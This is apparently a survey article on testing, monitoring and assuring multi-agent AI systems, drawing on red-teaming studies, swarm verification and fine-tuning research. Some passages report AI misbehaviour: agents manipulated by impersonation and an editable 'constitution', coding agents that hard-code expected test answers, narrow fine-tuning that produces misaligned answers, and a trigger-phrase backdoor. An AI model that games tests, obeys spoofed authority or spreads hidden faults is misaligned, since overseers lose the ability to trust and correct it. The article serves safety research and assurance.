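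People can also search for failures through open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail in any way they can think of. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave 20 AI researchers two weeks in February 2026 to red-team six agents with email accounts, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source framework, and talked to people and each other on the chat service Discord. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

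The study describes eleven main cases, nearly all of them failures, and five attempts that didn't go as the researchers planned, mostly because the agents resisted. In one of the failures, an agent disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret, but the secret message remained on the server. In another, a researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner and opened a new private channel. The agent accepted the false identity and deleted its own memory files.

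Some of the problems arose between agents. A researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to follow a "constitution" that the researcher could secretly edit. Ash later shared the document with another agent without being asked, which gave the researcher a way to influence that agent too. Testing Ash alone could not have revealed this spread.

When a researcher asked each of the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. When the agents discussed the request, Doug warned that the researcher was probing their systems, and Mira said it would refuse such requests in future. Shapira and colleagues found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted. In another case, both agents correctly rejected an email claiming that their owner's accounts had been stolen. But they checked the claim by asking the owner's Discord account, which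 was one of the accounts said to be stolen, so their agreement added little evidence that the claim was false.

*Agents of Chaos* shows that these failures can happen, which requires only one example of each. It doesn't estimate how often they happen, and readers can't calculate a failure rate because the researchers made many attempts and didn't record every unsuccessful one. The results also don't support a comparison of the two models, because the Kimi and Claude agents were on different servers, had different owners and faced different attacks. The set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to an agent.

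An agent's failure rate depends partly on how persistent the attacker is, so even a complete record would not yield a single rate. Ash at first refused the harmful instructions in its constitution about half the time, but complied in every case after the researcher reworded them. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, an attacker who made five attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

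### Predicting a model that nobody has tested

A developer could skip many tests if a new model's scores on other tests predicted how it would behave. The leave-one-out method in *Agent Behavior Maps* predicts success rates this way. Smith and colleagues attempted something related in the Concordia contest, whose organisers labelled each setting beforehand with the abilities it seemed to require. Agents scored 10 to 20 percentage points lower where they needed persuasion, negotiation, coordination, respect for conventions or the ability to discourage antisocial behaviour.

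Statistical models that used these labels, along with the setting and the agent's role, predicted scores significantly better than a constant guess. But a constant guess is easy to beat, and the organisers had already tested the agents whose scores were predicted. The results don't show that anyone could have forecast the score of a new entrant, especially one built on a different language model.

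Such predictions assume that a new model will follow the pattern of earlier ones. Saxena and colleagues found that bubbles in the asset market come mostly from models of middling ability. Weaker models can't project a price trend in a sophisticated way, while the most capable models tend to work out the fundamental value and forecast that. A forecaster who had seen only weak and middling models might conclude that greater ability makes bubbles more likely, which would be the wrong prediction for GPT-5 Mini.

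Besides ability, a model also needs a tendency to make aggressive forecasts, which general test scores are unlikely to capture. Measuring how the new model responds to other agents is more direct, but it still requires testing the model.

### When equal scores hide different behaviour

What testers measure can matter as much as how many tests they run. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) argue in their position paper *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* that testers should examine how agents reach their results as well as the results themselves. For example, two coding agents may pass the same tests, one by repairing the program and the other by writing the expected answers into it. Two customer-service agents may earn the same satisfaction ratings, although one solves problems and the other gives refunds without asking questions.

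Cherep and colleagues express this formally. Let $M(\pi)$ be the score of an agent with policy $\pi$, and let $\phi(\pi)$ be a property that matters, such as its strategy or its robustness. The score doesn't identify the property if there are two agents for which

$$M(\pi_A)=M(\pi_B)\quad\text{but}\quad\phi(\pi_A)\neq\phi(\pi_B)$$

A behavioural test supplies a further measurement $B$, taken from the agents' actions, which differs whenever the property differs.

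Prices were almost the same in markets made up only of Gemini-3-Flash copies as in markets made up only of GPT-5 Mini copies. But placing each model in a market with five trend-followers worked as a behavioural test that distinguished them, because they had opposite effects on a bubble.

The definition is easy to satisfy, since a complete log of everything an agent does would qualify. Finding a measurement short enough to compare across many agents is harder. The definition also treats $B$ as known exactly, but a tester has to estimate it from a limited number of runs.

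Cherep and colleagues propose three lines of research. The first is to develop automatic methods for inferring an agent's strategy from its sequence of actions. The second is to build realistic environments in which a tester can change one thing at a time. Their example is a system that alters prices, ratings and other details on shopping sites, which showed that agents were far more sensitive to such signals than human shoppers were. The third is to develop methods for studying agents that adapt to each other. They acknowledge that this is harder, because the tester has to describe each agent's behaviour as a response to the other agents' behaviour, and they don't offer a way to deal with the number of combinations.

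The paper would keep performance benchmarks, which it credits with much of the field's progress and considers effective when the score captures the property of interest. It argues that adding more scores, such as one for honesty and one for caution, has limits, because someone first has to discover which properties matter and how to measure them, and agents with the same set of scores can still use different strategies. It supports its position with examples and earlier studies, but doesn't measure how many additional faults behavioural tests would catch.

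Behavioural tests could also reduce the number of combinations if they showed which models are interchangeable. The 15 models of Saxena and colleagues, each tested in its own market, fall into three types: bubble-forming, biased but calm, and close to the fundamental value. Filling six places from three types gives only 28 compositions, or 1,400 runs at 50 each. But Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini belong to the same type, and using one to represent both would give a misleading result. They could each be given their own type, with the third model of that type, Gemini-2.5-Flash, assigned to whichever it resembles more in a rising market. This would raise the total to 84 compositions and 4,200 runs.

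## How can a population be assured when not every combination can be tested?

A developer who has tested 84 of the 38,760 possible markets still has to decide whether to deploy. That decision depends on an inference from the tested mixtures to the untested ones, and an assurance case sets out this inference so that others can check it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument. The claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable for its intended use. The evidence is what testers have observed. The argument explains why observations made under test conditions support a claim about the system in use.

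For example, the company with 5,000 variants of its purchasing agent might claim that at most 5% of them would approve a forged invoice. Its evidence is that none of 60 randomly chosen variants approved one. The company also has to explain why the 60 represent the rest, why the forgeries in the test resemble real ones, and why the agents will behave the same way next month.

Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part of the case for AI agents. They extracted 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, and found that the practices depend on eight assumptions that agents undermine. One is that a component will behave in the finished system much as it did in its own tests.

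### Why evidence about components does not add up

Richard and colleagues distinguish between testing at the level of the model, the agent and the deployed system. The model interprets information and chooses actions. The agent is the model with its memory, its tools and the software that runs it. The deployed system consists of several agents, the people who operate them and the organisation around them.

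In conventional software, a specification fixes what one component can send to another, so a tester can check each component against it. Between language-model agents, the input to one agent is whatever another agent happens to write. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that an agent fails on message $x$. If testers draw messages from a distribution $T$, and the other agents produce messages with a distribution $D$, the failure rates in testing and in use are

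$$\sum_x T(x)f(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_x D(x)f(x)$$

Suppose a purchasing agent wrongly approves 1% of ordinary forged invoices, but 60% of those that arrive with a note from another agent saying "already checked". If one in a thousand forged invoices in the test has such a note, the measured failure rate is about 1.1%. If half the forged invoices in deployment have one, the same agent's failure rate is 30.5%.

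Attackers can also exploit combinations of models. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker got unsafe output less than 3% of the time from each of two models alone, but 43% of the time when using them together.

Sometimes the result is wrong even though every component works correctly. In one of the military scenarios, separate agents plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan may be sound, but the three may be based on different troop positions and timetables, and the conflict appears only when someone combines them.

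Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "A collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Testing the whole system is therefore necessary, but the results may be inconclusive. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. For seven of them, the reported effects were smaller than the normal variation between runs. A tester has to measure that variation before attributing a difference to the design.

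### Safety requirements for a whole swarm

Engineers of robot swarms faced this problem before language-model agents existed. They program the individual robots, and the swarm's behaviour results from how the robots interact with each other and their surroundings. Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023), in *AERoS*, point out that existing robot standards cover individual machines but not hazards that arise at the level of the swarm. AERoS is an assurance process for such hazards, adapted from the University of York's guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems. It has six stages:

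1. Engineers describe the robots, their surroundings and the intended collective behaviour, and identify hazards.
2. They turn the hazards into measurable safety requirements for the swarm.
3. They decide what data the robots may use, which conditions and faults the tests must include, and how to measure the results.
4. They design rules for the individual robots, by hand or by a method such as evolutionary search, and test whether the swarm does its job.
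5. They check the swarm against each safety requirement, with a method that suits the requirement.
6. They install the rules on the real robots, test them in realistic conditions and record where behaviour differs from the earlier tests.

At every stage, the engineers also fill in a template for part of the safety argument. The completed templates together form the assurance case.

Abeywickrama and Wilson illustrate the process with a cloakroom in which robots collect, store and return visitors' jackets at events for 50 to 10,000 people. Some requirements apply to individual robots, such as staying below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a visitor. Others apply to the whole swarm, such as having no more than 10% of robots standing still outside the delivery area. A robot can obey the speed limit without knowing what the others do, but it cannot guarantee the 10% limit on its own.

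The requirements also cover faults. One limits the increase in stationary robots to 10% when half the robots have motor faults in half their wheels. Even a swarm of identical robots becomes heterogeneous when some of them break, and AERoS handles this by specifying acceptable behaviour for a few mixtures of working and faulty robots.

A safety engineer reviewed the cloakroom requirements, and the researchers checked all but one of them in a simulation of a 4 by 4 metre laboratory. They didn't work through the entire process for the cloakroom, and they left out robots that learn. The case study therefore shows how to organise the evidence, but it doesn't show that a cloakroom for 10,000 people would be safe.

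### Checking a swarm in four ways

In *A Multi-Level Corroborative Approach for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024), Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues at the University of Bristol later checked the same cloakroom requirements with a formal model, a simple simulation, a detailed simulation with realistic physics, and real robots. Five robots searched for three carriers (small platforms that hold the jackets) in an arena 3.7 metres square and took them to a delivery area. The robots were never supposed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit.

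| Method | Trials of 200 seconds | Seconds with a robot in the red zone |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | 1,000 | 14 |
| Detailed simulation | 10 | 46 |
| Real robots | 5 | 73 |

The formal model was a mathematical description of the swarm, with probabilities taken from the simulations. A program called PRISM explored every state the model could reach, a method called model checking. When the researchers asked whether a robot could ever enter the red zone, it returned a counterexample, a sequence of steps that ended with a robot in the zone.

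The swarm broke the rule under all four methods. The agreement between the simulations and the real robots is good evidence of a fault, because each simulation simplifies the world differently. The formal model adds less independent support, since its numbers came from the simulations.

A robot was in the red zone 7% of the time in the simple simulation and about 37% of the time in the physical trials. If the rule had allowed 10%, the swarm would have passed in the simple simulation but failed in reality. Five trials are too few to estimate the true figure precisely, and the cameras sometimes lost sight of robots under carriers, but the gap is large enough to make a narrow pass in simulation unconvincing.

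### Which methods assume identical robots?

The Bristol model doesn't follow each robot separately. It records only how many robots are in each of six states, such as searching or picking up a carrier. This simplification, called a counting abstraction, makes large swarms much easier to check. If each of $n$ robots can be in one of $s$ states, the number of combinations falls from

$$s^n\qquad\text{to}\qquad\binom{n+s-1}{s-1}$$

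For 50 robots with six states each, this is a reduction from about $8\times10^{38}$ to 3.5 million.

The saving depends on the robots being interchangeable, because the model doesn't record which robot is in which state. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) notes that the abstraction works only for homogeneous swarms. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) says the same of symmetry reduction, which treats arrangements as equivalent if they differ only in which robot is where. A modeller could keep a separate count for each type of robot, but two types with 25 robots each would give about 20 billion combinations, and counting would save nothing if every robot were different.

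Statistical model checking avoids this limitation by sampling runs of the system instead of exploring all its states. The tester only needs to be able to run the system and check each run for the property of interest (Legay and Delahaye, *Statistical Model Checking*, 2010). The system's members can all be different. *Approximate verification of swarm-based systems* (Herd, Luck and colleagues, 2015) proposes combining the method with simulations of individual robots to estimate how likely a swarm is to behave in a certain way.

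Suppose a tester wants to know whether a particular market of six models avoids bubbles in at least 90% of runs. The tester might choose to accept the market if the true rate is 95% or more and reject it if the rate is 85% or less. Either answer is tolerable in between. After $s$ calm runs and $b$ runs with a bubble, the tester calculates

$$L=\left(\frac{0.85}{0.95}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{0.15}{0.05}\right)^{b}$$

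The ratio $L$ measures how much better the higher rate explains the results than the lower rate does. To keep the chance of each kind of error to about 5%, the tester accepts the market when $L$ falls to 1/19 and rejects it when $L$ reaches 19. The tester can accept after 27 calm runs in a row, or reject if the test starts with three bubbles. Otherwise, each bubble adds about ten to the number of calm runs needed to accept. Because the tester can stop as soon as $L$ reaches either limit, this test usually takes fewer runs than one of fixed length.

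Legay and Delahaye warn that the method gives only a probable answer and needs a lot of computation when the tester wants high accuracy. It also requires every uncertain event to have a definite probability. A language model's random sampling meets this condition, but an attacker's choice of target and customers' choices of which agents to bring to a market do not. The tester has to fix the population's composition or assume how often each composition will occur, and the guarantee holds only under that assumption.

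### The cost of adding one language model

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) tried statistical model checking on a mixed population in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*. They used Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents of two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours are like them. One of the roughly 320 agents used a language model to judge its neighbours from short descriptions, and the rest followed the usual rule.

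They first tested four sizes of Qwen3.5 on the judging task alone. The two smaller models made mistakes or got stuck, while the two larger ones passed every check. They then ran the full simulation with the smaller of the two that passed. Over 60 steps, the share of agents satisfied with their neighbours rose from about 65% to nearly 100%, with or without the language model.

The check behind this result would probably have missed an agent that constantly misjudged its neighbours, unless its moves had set off many other moves. A single agent can directly change the share by only about 0.3 percentage points, and the researchers estimated the share with intervals up to 10 points wide.

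Twenty runs took about 2 seconds with the ordinary agents and 8,917 seconds, or almost two and a half hours, with one language-model agent. At that rate, twenty runs with language models as all 320 agents would take about 33 days if the computer handled one request at a time. Statistical model checking can in principle handle any mixture of agents, but language models may make the runs too slow or expensive.

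### Staged testing and the limits of one organisation's control

When it is uncertain whether test results will hold in real use, a developer can limit the damage if they don't. Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute in Australia recommend staged testing, which gradually increases a system's exposure to real consequences. For example, a company could first give its purchasing agents simulated invoices, then real invoices without the power to pay them, and then a small budget. It would move to the next stage only if the results were acceptable.

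Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations, data from actual use, comparisons with a suitable baseline, and red-teaming. No single method is reliable enough, so they look for agreement between methods with different weaknesses, much as the Bristol group did.

Their 2025 guidance assumes that one organisation controls every agent, which is often untrue. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes three tiers of governance. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents, as in an insurer's internal claims-processing system. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments, such as the public internet, no central authority governs the agents.

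The tier determines who can make an assurance case about the population. The insurer can fix the composition and test it before making a change. Members of a shared marketplace can agree to announce changes and report failures, but none can inspect or stop all the agents. On the open internet, a company doesn't know which agents its own will meet, so it can make claims about its own agent and the limits on what that agent can do, but few about the population.

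### Limits that hold for every composition

Richard and colleagues conclude that published methods don't support broad claims about how a whole system of agents will behave, but could support narrower ones if they mature. One such claim is that the system checks every high-consequence action against a rule before carrying it out. The check sits between the agent and its tools. If a purchasing agent tries to pay more than 1,000 euros without approval, the payment program blocks the payment, whatever the agent's reasoning.

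Such limits are particularly useful for mixed populations because they don't depend on which models are present. In the asset market of Saxena and colleagues, no participant may forecast more than 1,000. With a general cap $F$, the highest possible price is

$$p_{\max}=\frac{F+3}{1.05}$$

Lowering the cap to 312 would limit the price to 300, and a bubble requires a price above 300. We could therefore rule out bubbles in all 38,760 compositions with one line of algebra, without running any of them.

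This is easy in the market because its price equation is known. Prices could still swing widely below 300, and the cap would cause trouble if the asset's fundamental value rose above that level. In most environments, nobody knows how a limit on individual actions translates into a limit on the collective outcome. On Qi and Guan's ring road, for example, a separate safety program prevented every collision but not the traffic jams.

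It can also be hard to express a goal as a rule that a program can check. "Never pay more than 1,000 euros without approval" is precise, but "act in the company's interest" isn't. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest enforcing the boundaries of acceptable behaviour instead of trying to prove that an agent will pursue its whole mission correctly.

### Monitoring agents that change in use

An agent with memory can change its behaviour while its version number stays the same. Richard and colleagues propose first measuring its normal variation by running it repeatedly on the same tasks with the same model, tools and starting memory. A monitor can then flag any actions in use that fall outside this range. A monitor that keeps updating the range may miss a slow decline, so it also needs a fixed reference.

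The developer can keep a copy of the agent exactly as it was when it passed its tests, including its memory, to compare against the working agent. Both versions regularly receive the same sample of current work. If the copy rejects an invoice that the working agent repeatedly approves, something the working agent has stored since the tests may be responsible. Testers can change individual memories and repeat the task to find the cause.

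Removing a harmful memory from one agent may not be enough, because other agents may have copied it or acted on it. Deleting all the copies takes time, as does human intervention, but one agent in the attack on Hugging Face took a risky step within a minute of announcing it.

Monitoring each agent separately can also miss a change in the population. Near a tipping point, as in the earlier example of the shared post, replacing one agent in a hundred can greatly change the outcome while the average agent's behaviour barely changes. Operators therefore need to monitor the collective outcome, such as the spread of a post, the market price or the flow of traffic.

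### When does a changed population need new tests?

Richard and colleagues recommend reopening the assurance case for the whole system whenever its roster or structure changes. They don't accept a test of a new agent alone as evidence about the new team. They also suggest reopening the case when monitoring detects a large enough change in behaviour, even if nobody has announced a change to the system.

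On the ring road, an operator could go from free flow to a jam in every run just by adding copies of a model that was already there. A rule about new models would not cover this change, so the rule also has to cover the number of agents of each kind.

Nobody yet knows how large a change in behaviour should trigger new tests. Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue and acknowledge that the proposed thresholds have not been validated. With a low threshold, random variation triggers constant retesting, but with a high one, retesting may start only after the population has passed a tipping point. Many of the methods they discuss come from recent preprints, and no one has tested them in military command and control. Their review covers only public documents, so better answers may exist in classified programmes.

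### What developers test in practice

Ordinary development practice falls far short of these proposals. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests in 39 open-source frameworks for building agents and 439 applications built with them. More than 70% of the testing effort went into predictable parts, such as tools and the code that coordinates workflows, and less than 5% into the part where the language model plans and acts. About 1% of the tests covered prompts.

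Developers have good reasons to test the predictable parts, which are easy to check and cause many failures. They also adapt familiar methods to variable output, for example by checking that an answer contains a required item instead of matching it word for word against an expected answer. Methods designed for language models, such as the DeepEval testing tool, appeared in only about 1% of cases.

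The lack of prompt tests matters most when a provider updates a model. The tools and workflows still pass their tests, but the new model may interpret the same prompt differently. Hasan and colleagues recommend rerunning a fixed set of prompt tests to catch such changes. Their study counts unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, so it doesn't show how much other testing companies do. But a developer who relies only on tool and workflow tests would have little warning that a member of a population had changed.

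### How rules treat modified models and devices

Regulators also have to decide when a modified system counts as a new one. For general-purpose AI models, the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines base this decision mainly on computing power. The rough test is that a company modifying another company's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's legal duties then cover only the modification.

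Most fine-tuning uses far less computing power than that. The test is a practical way to assign legal duties, but it doesn't measure changes in behaviour. Narrow fine-tuning that uses very little computing power can cause emergent misalignment. A company could also release thousands of different variants without becoming the provider of a new model under this test.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise some changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer of AI-enabled software describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what risks they could bring. If the FDA authorises the device with this plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Richard and colleagues mention such plans as a possible model for military agents that change in service.

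A similar plan for a population could list the permitted models, the maximum number of each and the tests that the whole group must pass after a change. An insurer could follow one for its internal agents. A marketplace would need all its members to accept the plan and report their changes. Nobody could enforce it on the open internet.

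## How do developers weigh specialised designs against controllability?

A team of specialists tends to outperform a uniform team when a task contains separate jobs that no single behaviour covers well. It is also harder to control, because each specialist needs its own tests, narrow training can damage behaviour far outside the specialism, and specialists that exchange messages can fail in ways that a single system can't. Developers therefore look for designs that keep part of the performance gain with fewer differences between systems to test.

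### When does dividing the work pay?

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, give a mathematical answer for teams that share one reward. Each agent divides one unit of effort among $M$ tasks. A function $T_j$ turns the agents' efforts on task $j$, written $a_j$, into a score, and a function $U$ combines the scores into the team's reward:

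$$R=U\big(T_1(a_1),\dots,T_M(a_M)\big)$$

The heterogeneity gain is the best reward agents can earn when each may divide its effort differently, minus the best they can earn when all must divide it the same way.

Suppose two robots guard two doors. A door's safety score is the largest share of time that either robot spends guarding it, and the building's score is the lower of the two door scores. If each robot guards a different door full time, the building scores 1. If both robots must behave alike, they do best by splitting their time equally between the doors, and the building scores 0.5. Letting the robots specialise therefore raises the building's score by 0.5, or by $(M-1)/M$ with $M$ robots and $M$ doors.

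Now suppose the robots carry boxes out of two rooms, and each room's score is the robots' average effort there. Two robots that split their time evenly do as well as two that take one room each, so specialising gains nothing. Specialising does help if a robot can't split its time, because two identical robots would then both go to the same room and leave the other one full.

Whether specialists do better depends on whether tasks reward uneven effort across agents. If concentrating the same total effort in fewer agents always raises a task's score, and every task counts towards the reward, specialists earn more than agents that all divide their effort the same way, unless the best uniform plan puts every agent on one task. If concentrating effort never raises the score, specialising doesn't increase the reward.

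Amir and colleagues also trained agents in simulated games of tag, football and goal capture, and the results agreed with the theory. But the advantage of separate policies disappeared as the agents could observe more. With enough information, copies of one policy can do different jobs because they are in different situations. A developer may therefore get a division of labour without building different systems.

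### Soccer, corridors and a narrowing gap

Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained simulated soccer teams at several fixed levels of System Neural Diversity, the average difference between members' actions. In five-a-side games where players could push the ball but not kick it, teams with a moderate level scored in nearly every match against a hand-coded opponent. Uniform teams averaged 0.75 on a scale where 1 means scoring in every match and −1 means conceding in every match. One player in a diverse team became a goalkeeper without being assigned the role. Players in uniform teams often all chased the ball.

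The researchers then ran 10,000 matches between their best diverse team and their best uniform team, and the diverse team won 50.6%. Some of the rest may have been draws, because a match could end without a goal. Running this many matches gives a precise estimate of the difference between these two teams, but each team is only one trained example of its design, and training with another seed might give a different margin.

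More diversity wasn't always better. In two-a-side games without kicking, a diversity level of 0.2 worked best, while 0.1 and 0.5 did worse. When Bettini and colleagues set no limit on diversity in the five-a-side game with kicking, the players became extremely different from one another and failed to learn the task, apparently because they no longer shared basic skills such as dribbling.

Specialisation sometimes made behaviour easier to anticipate. In one version, the players had three different bodies and always trained from the same starting formation. When Bettini and colleagues then lined them up in random order, the diverse players kept their roles. The uniform players, which had been inferring their roles from their positions, all used the same strategy regardless of their bodies.

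Giving each copy an identifier can replace some of this diversity, but not always all of it. In a maze with food at the end of four corridors, a shared policy improved when each agent received an identifying number, but it still learned more slowly and earned less reward than a team that had to maintain a minimum level of diversity.

To test recovery from disturbance, the researchers had two linked robots, one larger than the other, pass through two gaps. At first, both gaps were wide enough for either robot. When one gap narrowed, the success rates of both the uniform and the diverse team fell to about 50%. Only the diverse team learned to send the larger robot through the larger gap. The researchers then widened the narrow gap, and both teams recovered fully. When they narrowed it again, the diverse team was unaffected, but the uniform team again failed half the time.

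Between the two disturbances, the teams had the same score but very different abilities. A hidden ability to find the right gap is welcome, but a tester who looked only at the scores would also miss a harmful ability.

Studies of evolved robots also found that the best design depends on the task. In 2001, Mitchell Potter, Lisa Meeden and Alan Schultz evolved robot shepherds to drive another robot into a pen. Specialists became useful when the job required more distinct skills, such as fending off a predator as well as herding, but not when the job was only made harder. In a 2009 foraging study, Markus Waibel, Laurent Keller and Dario Floreano found that teams of genetically identical robots did best when individuals had to make sacrifices for the team.

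### Mixed language-model teams at equal cost

In *X-MAS*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 27 language models in five roles, such as planning an answer and revising one, across five fields. No model was best in every role and field, and the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 revised code slightly better than the 72-billion version. The researchers then took three existing designs for multi-agent teams and one of their own, and gave each role a model that had done well in it. Average accuracy was higher than in the best single-model version of the same design, by 2.3 to 3.2 percentage points for the existing designs and 5.7 points for their own.

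The largest gain came from mixing ordinary chat models with reasoning models, which raised one team's score on a set of 2024 competition mathematics problems from 23% to 70%. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of mixing, since the same team scored zero when the reasoning model filled every role. That model solved 27% to 40% of the problems in two other team designs, so it probably failed at some roles rather than at mathematics.

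A carelessly chosen mixture of models can perform much worse than a single-model team. Ye and colleagues also tried five plausible but arbitrary assignments of models to roles. Three did slightly better than the single-model teams, and one did slightly worse than the best single-model team. The fifth solved only 24.8% of problems in a test where the better single-model teams solved about 80%.

Mixed teams may also cost more to run, so a fair comparison has to hold cost constant. Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, did this for teams with a planner and an executor, which carries out the plan. For a planner $p$ and an executor $q$, they calculated what a developer could get for the same money by sending some tasks to a team made only of $p$ and the rest to a team made only of $q$:

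$$A_{\text{base}}=A_p+w\,(A_q-A_p),\qquad w=\frac{c_{pq}-c_p}{c_q-c_p}$$

Here $A_p$ and $A_q$ are the accuracies of the two uniform teams, $c_p$ and $c_q$ are their costs per task, and $c_{pq}$ is the mixed team's cost per task. The share $w$ is between 0 and 1. If one uniform team solves 40% of tasks at 1 dollar per task and the other solves 60% at 3 dollars per task, a mixed team that costs 2 dollars per task has to solve more than 50% to be worth building.

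The results varied widely. On software repairs, GPT-5.4 as planner with MiniMax-M2.7 as executor beat its baseline by 44 points. With the roles reversed, the pair scored 8.1 points below the baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 planning for GLM-5.1 scored 36 points below its baseline. (The study's introduction attributes the 36-point loss to reversing the roles in the first pair, but the detailed results attribute it to Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1.) The best gains were 27.8 points for general tool use and 12.4 for medical records. Mixing models made almost no difference in finance, where all four had similar scores.

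These are the extremes of 12 mixed pairs in each of five fields, so luck probably inflates the best figures. Finding the right assignment is also difficult in practice, because the number of options grows quickly with the number of roles. Four models can fill two roles in 16 ways and five roles in 1,024 ways. Jiang and colleagues reduce the search by measuring which role limits the team's performance and trying better models only in that role. Expensive models are often unnecessary in the other roles. In *Dr. MAS* (2026), using smaller models for two of the three roles in a search team kept performance nearly the same and cut the cost of model calls by 41.8%.

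Assigning agents different roles helps much less when they all use the same model. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, built a planner, an executor and a critic on the same 7-billion-parameter model and used an evolutionary search to improve their prompts. They gave this search as many model calls in total as a search for a good single agent. On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulator, the three-agent team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within chance. The team used 32.2 calls per task and the single agent 18.0. The search had left the planner's and critic's prompts empty, and the critic never changed the executor's decision.

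Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found more support for diversity. Two different agents could match or exceed sixteen similar ones, because similar agents repeat each other. In the researchers' model, the uncertainty left after consulting $K$ independent sources of evidence is at most $(1-\alpha)^K$ of the original, where $\alpha$ measures how much each source adds. With $\alpha=0.5$, two sources leave at most 25% and four leave at most about 6%. Sixteen similar agents may provide little more evidence than one source. The experiments used small models from 2024, whose errors may overlap less than those of stronger models.

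Developers can often get this benefit without letting the agents talk to each other. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compares debates between small language models with votes on answers that the models had already written. Debate beat the matching vote only in teams of uniformly strong models, and only by 0.44 percentage points. It never beat the best available way of combining the same answers. A vote is also easier to control, because no agent reacts to another and tests of individual agents remain informative.

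The evidence is weaker for longer jobs. *AgentRoom* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 working with OpenAI's Codex against two copies of Sonnet. A language-model judge gave the mixed pair's code a higher score, but the mixed pair's programs passed half as many tests. The judge scored only three runs of the mixed pair, and the test average covers only four, so neither result is reliable.

### Narrow training with broad side effects

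Developers can make specialists by assigning existing models to roles, which leaves their weights unchanged, or by fine-tuning, which brings a different risk. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to do one narrow bad thing could change its behaviour broadly, including on unrelated tasks.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code, without mentioning the security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including praise for enslaving humans and advice to take dangerous doses of medicine. The original model gave none. On a broader set of questions chosen before the experiment, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

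Two control experiments helped narrow down the cause. Training on the same number of secure examples did not cause this damage, and training on insecure code that the user had requested to teach a security class did not either. The damage therefore depended on the assistant apparently deceiving the user, and not only on the flaws in the code.

In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. The model gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and seemed normal otherwise. A tester who didn't know the phrase would have had little chance of finding the problem.

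Other groups soon reproduced the effect. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, even in models as small as half a billion parameters. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, a higher rate than training on insecure code had produced. Researchers at OpenAI found that further training on a few hundred good examples could restore alignment, so developers can sometimes repair the damage with little extra training once someone has noticed it.

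Changing the training schedule seems to help less. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* describes training models on one narrow task in different ways, none of which produced a clearly better-aligned model at the same training loss.

Misalignment can also spread between variants. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on Betley's insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any answer that contained one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining answers could still make it misaligned. The researchers observed the effect only between models with the same base. A company that builds all its specialists from one base, and lets one generate training data for another, may therefore spread a fault that nobody can see in the data.

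These experiments deliberately used bad data, unlike most specialist training. But Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless questions and answers also weakened refusals. Developers can't assume that a model's safety results still hold after it is specialised, even if the training data looks harmless.

### Are bounded services easier to control than one general agent?

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made the best-known case for specialists in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He argued that very capable AI could consist of a growing range of services rather than one agent with its own goals. Each service would do a bounded task with bounded resources and then stop. One might design a bridge, another check the design, and a third improve the software both use. Together, such services could eventually do anything a general agent could.

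Drexler thought each specialised service would be easier to control because its developers could specify the task, limit the information it receives and compare its output with that of competing services. He also thought people could make collusion difficult by using systems with different training, knowledge and roles. For example, a system that checks a bridge design has little reason to help hide faults if it shares no history with the system that produced the design and gains nothing from approving a bad one.

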